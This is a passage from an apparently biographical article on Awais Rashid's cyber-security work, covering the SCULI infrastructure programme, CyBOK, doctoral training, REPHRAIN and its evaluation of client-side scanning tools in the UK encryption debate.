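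Rashid and colleagues object that such safeguards rest on assumptions about who will attack, how people will use the system and what it will connect to. Infrastructure outlasts those assumptions. Attackers change their methods quickly, while changing a railway or a power system can cost hundreds of millions or even billions of pounds. Some old equipment can't take modern protections because it must respond within a fixed time or be formally proven safe. Other parts belong to outside companies. Users also find ways round security rules that hinder their work.

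Rashid and colleagues think Digital Security by Design, a British programme to build protection against memory errors into computer hardware, holds great promise. But it protects against only certain attacks. Programmers can still introduce vulnerabilities, and an attacker with physical access may be able to supercool a memory chip and read its data.

They conclude that some parts of a large system will always be compromised, or at best partly trusted. An operator can't shut down a whole transport network just because somebody has taken over one traffic signal. The network has to keep running within safe limits, perhaps at reduced capacity, and stop the damage from spreading.

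To do this, operators would need to know how secure the system is, and nobody can yet measure that well. Existing methods assume that engineers know in advance what to measure and can put instruments everywhere. Combining systems is difficult too. In principle, joining two systems shouldn't weaken the security rules of either, but the usual ways of enforcing rules assume that one organisation, or a formal partnership, is in charge. When nobody is in charge, companies depend on service contracts and often discover violations only afterwards.

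Rashid and colleagues also want continual assurance, meaning evidence during operation that the system is still secure enough to rely on. Their last concern is how organisations respond to an attack. Each organisation has its own playbook of instructions, often just a printed text or flow chart. If an attack spreads from an electricity company to a railway, the two teams may be following playbooks that nobody has compared.

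The paper was the first publication of SCULI (Securing Convergent Ultra-large Scale Infrastructures), a programme that Rashid is leading from September 2024 to August 2029. According to the University of Bristol, EPSRC is funding it with £6.8 million. Researchers at Oxford and Lancaster are also taking part. The programme's planned results are new measures of security, ways to combine protection across old and new systems, detection during operation, and playbooks for whole infrastructures. These closely match the four problems in the paper, which reports no experiments and is best read as the programme's agenda.

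### The case for building security in

Real attacks support the premise that operators must plan for compromised equipment. In December 2025, attackers linked to the Russian group Sandworm compromised remote units, firewalls and communications gateways at Polish electricity substations, according to a 2026 opinion article in CyberScoop.

But many devices are much easier to attack than they need to be. In *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*, Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari (2023) inspected 45 families of industrial products from ten major vendors, all in active use. Every one had at least one trivial vulnerability. The 53 weaknesses they reported came from insecure design and allowed attackers to take devices offline, change their settings or run code of their own. Better design could have prevented many of these weaknesses, and operators with more secure devices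 would have fewer compromised ones to deal with.

Design can also do more for plants that haven't been built yet, because their designers still have choices that the owner of a forty-year-old plant mostly doesn't. deCastro, Rowland and Eggers (2025) explained in *Advances in Cybersecurity by Design Leveraging Complementary Frameworks of CIE and TCA* that American nuclear plants place security around the outside, with strict access control and armed guards. This has worked, but it restricts the remote and autonomous operation that could make new reactors cheaper to build and run.

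Rashid and colleagues are surely right that nobody can secure every aspect of a system by design, but advocates of good design had already allowed for this. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) advises engineers to recover from breaches "rather than trying to prevent all of them". *Cybersecurity* (2022) lists recovery as a general design principle and tells designers always to assume that security could fail. The CyberScoop article, which is about data centres, even uses "secure-by-design" for sites where an attacker who gets into one device can't use it to cause a wider failure. That is very close to what Rashid and colleagues want, and a railway can keep running with a compromised signal only if somebody has designed it to.

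The crossed-out title therefore exaggerates the disagreement. SCULI announced the paper as *Beyond Security-by-design*, which suits the text better. Rashid has also led research on whether programmers are ready to work with new secure hardware, which suggests he sees some value in it.

The paper's more original point is about scale. *Cybersecurity* gives the example of a backup login system that takes over when the main one is compromised, which works if one owner controls both. No single owner controls a web of power grids, railways and suppliers. The US National Academies' report *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) likewise found that growing interconnection increases the need for systems that can withstand the compromise of individual parts, and that no existing metrics are good enough to predict or verify a system's security. This supports the paper's diagnosis but also suggests how hard it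 will be for SCULI to deliver the predictable security it promises. Meanwhile, an operator with a limited budget has to choose between replacing weak devices and preparing to run with them, and the paper offers no way to compare the two.

### AI-enabled systems

In the 2025 paper, Rashid and colleagues mention that attackers use artificial intelligence to write malicious software. They also call for research into how people and machines should share decisions during an attack, but don't discuss how to secure AI systems.

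Rashid commented on AI more directly when Bristol became a partner in PETRAS, a national centre for the security of internet-connected devices. He held Bristol's PETRAS grant from 2019 to 2023. Epigram, the university's student newspaper, quoted him as calling "[IoT technologies and AI]" "a central focus of our cyber security research". The bracketed words are the newspaper's, so exactly what he was referring to is uncertain. UWEcyber (2023), a research group at the University of the West of England, noted that CyBOK, the reference work he edits, had since gained supplementary guides on the security and privacy of AI and on the use of AI for security.

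## National programmes led from Bristol: doctoral training, CyBOK and REPHRAIN

Alongside his group's research, Rashid runs national programmes that train researchers, define what people in cyber security should know, and study online harm. The programmes depend on public grants that last a few years, two of which were due to end in 2026.

### Doctoral training with Bath

In October 2019 Bristol and the University of Bath launched TIPS-at-Scale, a centre for doctoral training in trust, identity, privacy and security in large infrastructures. Such centres take in a group of PhD students each year and train them together. Rashid was the director, and Adam Joinson, a professor of information systems at Bath, was his deputy. In the University of Bristol's *New centre to train future leaders in cyber security* (2019), Rashid argued that solutions had to consider people as well as hardware and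 software, which is why the centre mixed disciplines. A second centre with Bath, Cyber Secure Everywhere, builds on the first. Its grant runs from April 2024 to September 2032, according to Rashid's University of Bristol profile.

Students spend their first year on taught courses and short projects. The University of Bristol's *Taught Modules* describes a foundations course that covers two subjects from CyBOK each fortnight, such as hardware security and cryptography. Lectures fill the first week. Students then form groups that mix disciplines, and each group reads a research paper and presents a critique of it to the class in the second week.

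Other courses cover human behaviour, research methods and risk in connected infrastructures. Each student also chooses a specialism from internet-connected devices, industrial control systems and secure software engineering.

At the start of the spring term, companies and academics present problems at workshops called sandpits, where students look for research to try out. Each student then does two placements of two to four weeks, one with a company or other organisation and one with their main supervisor. A placement is probably too short to solve a company's problem, but long enough to find out whether the problem would make a good thesis.

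According to a 2022 biography of Rashid for USENIX, an American computing association, the doctoral training centre takes at least ten students a year. The University of Bristol's *About the Centre* reports more than 50 students since 2019. The university's *Bristol leaps ahead in training next generation of leaders* (2024) reported that Cyber Secure Everywhere was one of nine Bristol centres sharing £57 million. That is an average of about £6.3 million each, though the university didn't say how the money was divided. The nine centres expected to have more than 500 students in total, all with four years of funding.

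### The case for more British investment

Soon after the first centre opened, Rashid, Hankin and Schneider (2020) argued in *The future of the UK's Cyber Security Research Position in the World* that Britain was spending too little on such work. They compared what governments had spent on university research specifically in cyber security, leaving out projects that had won money in general competitions. The middle column below adds the later years of awards that had already begun.

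| Country | 2012 to 2019 (£ million) | Including later years (£ million) | 2012 to 2019 as a share of GDP (UK = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 77 | 126 | 1 |
| France | 97 | 104 | 1.34 |
| Germany | 111 | 454 | 1.07 |
| Israel | 24 | 30 | 2.3 |
| Singapore | 64 | 81 | 6.5 |
| USA | 356 | 528 | 0.62 |

Rashid and colleagues concluded that Britain spent much less than its major competitors, both in absolute terms and as a percentage of GDP. Their figures support this only for France and Germany, and Germany's lead as a share of GDP was small. The United States spent a smaller share of its GDP than Britain did, while Israel and Singapore spent less in total.

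The gap may be wider than the table shows. The American figures are probably too low because some records were missing. Other countries often pay for doctoral students through universities' general budgets, which the study didn't count. British grants also cover part of the cost of existing staff and buildings, so less of the money goes to new research.

Germany's plans are the best evidence for their case. Germany had committed about £343 million for the years after 2019, compared with Britain's £49 million, and much of the German money was for a few large, permanent centres. Britain had spread its money over nearly 40 universities. Its Academic Centres of Excellence, which had grown in number from eight to 19, had each received only £20,000 to £80,000, for events and contact with government and industry rather than research.

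The paper called for large, long-term research clusters, more doctoral funding and national experimental facilities. Doctoral centres in cyber security had £17.8 million at the time, compared with £100 million for those in artificial intelligence. The paper cited Bristol's industrial testbed as one example of a facility that had grown on small grants and university money.

The NCSC paid for the study but, according to its authors, had no influence on it. They also disclosed research funding from the NCSC and EPSRC. Researchers like them would benefit if the government took their advice, so the spending figures deserve more weight than the conclusion that Britain needed a "step change".

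### An agreed body of knowledge

CyBOK, the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge, is a free reference work that sets out the foundations of the field. *External resources*, from the Australian university UNSW, explains that before CyBOK, cyber security had several skills frameworks and curriculum guides but no consensus on what counted as established knowledge. In physics, by contrast, students in any country learn much the same basic material. Software engineering already had a body of knowledge, which served as a model for CyBOK.

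Rashid is editor-in-chief of CyBOK, which the British government has funded since 2017. The project team analysed existing texts and consulted the field through workshops, interviews, a survey and position papers, according to The Investment Association, a British trade body for fund managers. From this they chose 19 "knowledge areas", including cryptography, forensics, human factors, and law and regulation. Experts wrote and reviewed the text for each area, and the wider community commented.

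Version 1.0 of CyBOK appeared in October 2019. In an opening presentation, Rashid counted 110 experts, 828 pages, 1,839 sources and 1,597 comments. Version 1.1 brought the number of areas to 21 by adding applied cryptography, which covers the use of cryptographic systems in practice, and formal methods, which verify the security properties of critical systems (Rashid and Schneider, 2021, *From CyBOK 1.0 to 1.1*). CyBOK now has more than 1,000 pages.

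Anyone can propose a change or a new area, and the editors also ask experts to check whether existing areas need updating. A steering committee from industry, universities and professional bodies advises on additions and revisions.

The NCSC uses CyBOK to describe what its certified degrees and assured commercial training courses contain. An index of more than 13,000 terms helps universities do the same. For example, a lecturer who teaches botnets (networks of hijacked computers) can look up the term and find it under malware and attack technologies. Once the whole degree is mapped this way, the university can see how much of it falls in each area and where there are gaps. Rashid (2024), in *Foundations and Resources for the Community*, reported that 51 university degrees and six professional programmes had such mappings. These figures show how widely universities use CyBOK as a common vocabulary,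 but not whether their graduates are better at the work.

Practitioners were slower to take an interest. Security Boulevard's *I CyBOK* (2020) praised CyBOK as "free and information-packed" but argued that the wider industry had paid it too little attention. CyBOK's length and format probably don't help, and the project has funded a study of a more accessible wiki version (CyBOK, 2025).

A more basic limitation is that CyBOK deliberately leaves subjects out of its main text while their foundations are still unsettled. This keeps passing fashions out of degree courses, but it also keeps new threats out of the main text until experts agree about them. The clearest case is artificial intelligence, which CyBOK covers in separate guides. The security and privacy of AI systems are in a "knowledge guide", its format for emerging subjects, which comes with laboratory exercises in machine learning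 for teachers to use. The use of AI to defend other systems is in a "topic guide", its format for practical applications that draw on several areas.

Under CyBOK's *Review and update process of Knowledge Guides (KGs) and Topic Guides (TGs)*, from February 2026, the executive board must consider promoting a guide to a knowledge area, and so into the main work, whenever the board makes a major change to that guide. AI security changes so quickly that the board could have to consider this often, but that speed is also a reason to doubt that the field's foundations are settled.

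In February 2023 the plan was to transfer CyBOK within three years to the UK Cyber Security Council, a professional body, which would run it after the government grant. In November 2024 the project announced that it would instead become a community interest company (CIC), a type of British company that must work for public benefit. The Companies House page *CYBOK CIC* lists Rashid and four others as directors from 5 November 2024.

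One of the company's early tasks was to find money for the period after summer 2026, when the handover was due to finish. Rashid's CyBOK grant was due to end that July. In April 2026 the NCSC's *Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK)* still gave that summer as the completion date.

### REPHRAIN

Rashid's other national programme is REPHRAIN, the National Research Centre on Privacy, Harm Reduction and Adversarial Influence Online, which began with a grant from a 2020 competition. It studies how to protect people online when protecting one group may harm another. Bristol leads it with University College London, Bath, King's College London and Edinburgh. Its researchers come from fields including law, design and criminology.

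REPHRAIN reported initial funding of £8.6 million over three years. By 2022 it had more than 80 researchers at 11 universities, and 25 partners in government, industry and charities. It aimed to be a "single front door" through which government, companies and the public could reach researchers in the field.

A second phase began in September 2024, with a grant due to end on 31 March 2026. A smaller project, on linking data about online harm and street crime, had the same end date. REPHRAIN published new team profiles in February 2026, which suggests that it expected to continue but doesn't show that it had new funding.

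### Scanning messages before encryption

REPHRAIN's best-known work concerns a dispute over private messages. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles a message and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it, so the company running the service can't read messages or search them for images of child sexual abuse. One proposed solution is client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks each picture before it is encrypted.

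In September 2021 the British government launched the Safety Tech Challenge Fund, which gave five projects £85,000 each to build prototypes. Some checked pictures against a database of known abuse images by comparing hashes, short codes calculated from each file, so the phone didn't need to hold the abuse images themselves. Others used AI to recognise abuse images that nobody had catalogued before.

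The government asked REPHRAIN to evaluate all five. *Towards a Framework for Evaluating CSAM Prevention and Detection Tools* (Peersman, Tomas Llanos and colleagues, 2023) described the result as the first independent public evaluation of industry tools for protecting children online. Rashid directed the centre but was not an author. Two of the authors, Claudia Peersman and Corinne May-Chahal, had worked with him at Lancaster.

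The evaluators published draft criteria in March 2022, invited comments for two weeks and settled on nine in July:

| Criterion | Examples of what they asked |
|---|---|
| Human-centred design | Who receives reports, and does the tool avoid harming victims again? |
| Human rights | Does the tool scan everyone, and would something less intrusive work? |
| Security | What protects the tool against attack and misuse? |
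| Performance | How realistic was the test data, and can users evade detection? |
| Transparency | Who can audit the software and the database of known images? |
| Accountability | Can users challenge a decision promptly? |
| Fairness | How does the tool perform for victims of different ages, genders and ethnicities? |
| State of the art | Does the tool draw on recent research? |
| Maintainability | Can developers easily update or repair it? |

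The evaluators found that none of the tools would weaken the encryption itself. But they concluded that a service using the tools couldn't guarantee confidentiality, because the tools checked everything users meant to send privately. In some cases the tools might also collect users' content to train AI models.

The evaluation provides less evidence about how well the tools detect abuse. In slides on the project, Peersman, May-Chahal and colleagues described a qualitative analysis of progress reports, meetings with the suppliers and other available information. They recorded whether each tool had measures to meet the criteria. This was a reasonable way to examine prototypes built in five months, but it can't show how many abuse images a finished product would catch or how many innocent ones it would flag.

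According to the slides, the evaluation was neither an endorsement nor a disapproval of the tools. But in July 2023, as Parliament debated the Online Safety Bill, REPHRAIN cited the report as showing that the technology "was not fit as a solution". The finding on confidentiality supports that position if private messages must remain confidential for all users, so the position depends on a judgement about rights as much as on a test result.

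In *A well-executed exercise in snake oil evaluation* (Bentham's Gaze, 2023), an outside expert was harsher about the tools. He called the challenge "intellectually dishonest" because nobody can learn anything from a properly encrypted message, and a tool that scans a message before it is encrypted has nothing to do with encryption. He praised the evaluators, but he had sat on the panel that awarded REPHRAIN its grant.

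### Rashid's position and the reply

On the BBC's *Newsnight* in 2023, Rashid compared scanning to making everyone walk around with "a surveillance camera attached". REPHRAIN also reported his warning that Britain could lose its standing in security and privacy.

Two years later, Rashid made his fullest case in *Weakening end-to-end encryption considered harmful*, written with May-Chahal and Peersman. The article argued that encryption didn't cause child abuse and that removing encryption wouldn't end the abuse. The police already lacked the staff to deal with the material they could find. When they acted against websites, offenders moved to file-sharing networks and then to hidden services. Victims also needed private channels to report abuse safely, which encryption can provide. The article called for better reporting systems, work to make children less vulnerable, and varied test data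 so that independent researchers could check detection tools.

In support of scanning, the UK government argued that encryption makes it significantly harder for companies to protect children from grooming and to help the police catch people who share abuse images. According to Computer Weekly's *Companies propose scanning content pre-encryption to fight CSAM*, firms in the challenge said they could scan pictures before encryption without compromising privacy. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, tested one of the tools in a simulated messaging service. It concluded that software could stop people from uploading known images and that the tool had potential, but only alongside other measures. The IWF was a partner in that project, so it wasn't neutral.

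Some of Rashid's arguments don't answer this claim. Encryption can make abuse harder to detect without causing it, and he accepts in his article that more detection might be technically possible without encryption. His argument that offenders would move elsewhere would also count against police work on file-sharing networks, which his own iCOP software supported. He and his co-authors warned that scanners could mistake family photographs for abuse, but this is mainly a problem for AI that judges new images and much less of a problem for software that looks for known ones.

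Their argument about misuse is stronger and applies to both. Software that compares pictures with a list works the same way whatever the list contains, so a later government could add images connected with political protest, and users could not easily tell. John Morris had worried about compulsory monitoring when Isis began in 2008, and Rashid now shares much of that concern. Supporters could propose independent audits of the list, but the audits would have to work even if a government wanted to change it.

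Ministers denied that they wanted to weaken encryption. According to Computer Weekly's *UK minister fails to reassure tech companies over encryption risk*, the minister Stephen Parkinson promised that regulators wouldn't use the scanning power until scanning was "technically feasible". The power became section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023, which lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, issue "technology notices" to services.

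What counts as feasible has therefore become important. The Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024) recommended using REPHRAIN's criteria to decide this and said client-side scanning should fail them. Index on Censorship's *Breaking encryption is legally & practically unworkable* (2025) argued that the notices would effectively end access to encrypted messaging in Britain and breach human rights law. Both organisations oppose scanning, so their support doesn't show that the criteria have persuaded supporters of scanning.

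### Advisory roles and the Turing fellowship

In May 2023 REPHRAIN listed Rashid as chair of the scientific advisory board of RISCS and a member of the advisory board for EPSRC's Digital Economy programme. He also advised two German centres, CROSSING and ATHENE. In 2020 he and his co-authors had cited ATHENE, among other large centres, as an example for Britain.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, made him one of 30 fellows from Bristol. His university profile still lists him as a fellow, but a 2024 biography from KIOS, a research centre at the University of Cyprus, dates the fellowship from 2018 to 2021. The biography is probably right, since it gives exact years and the profile also describes other finished roles in the present tense.
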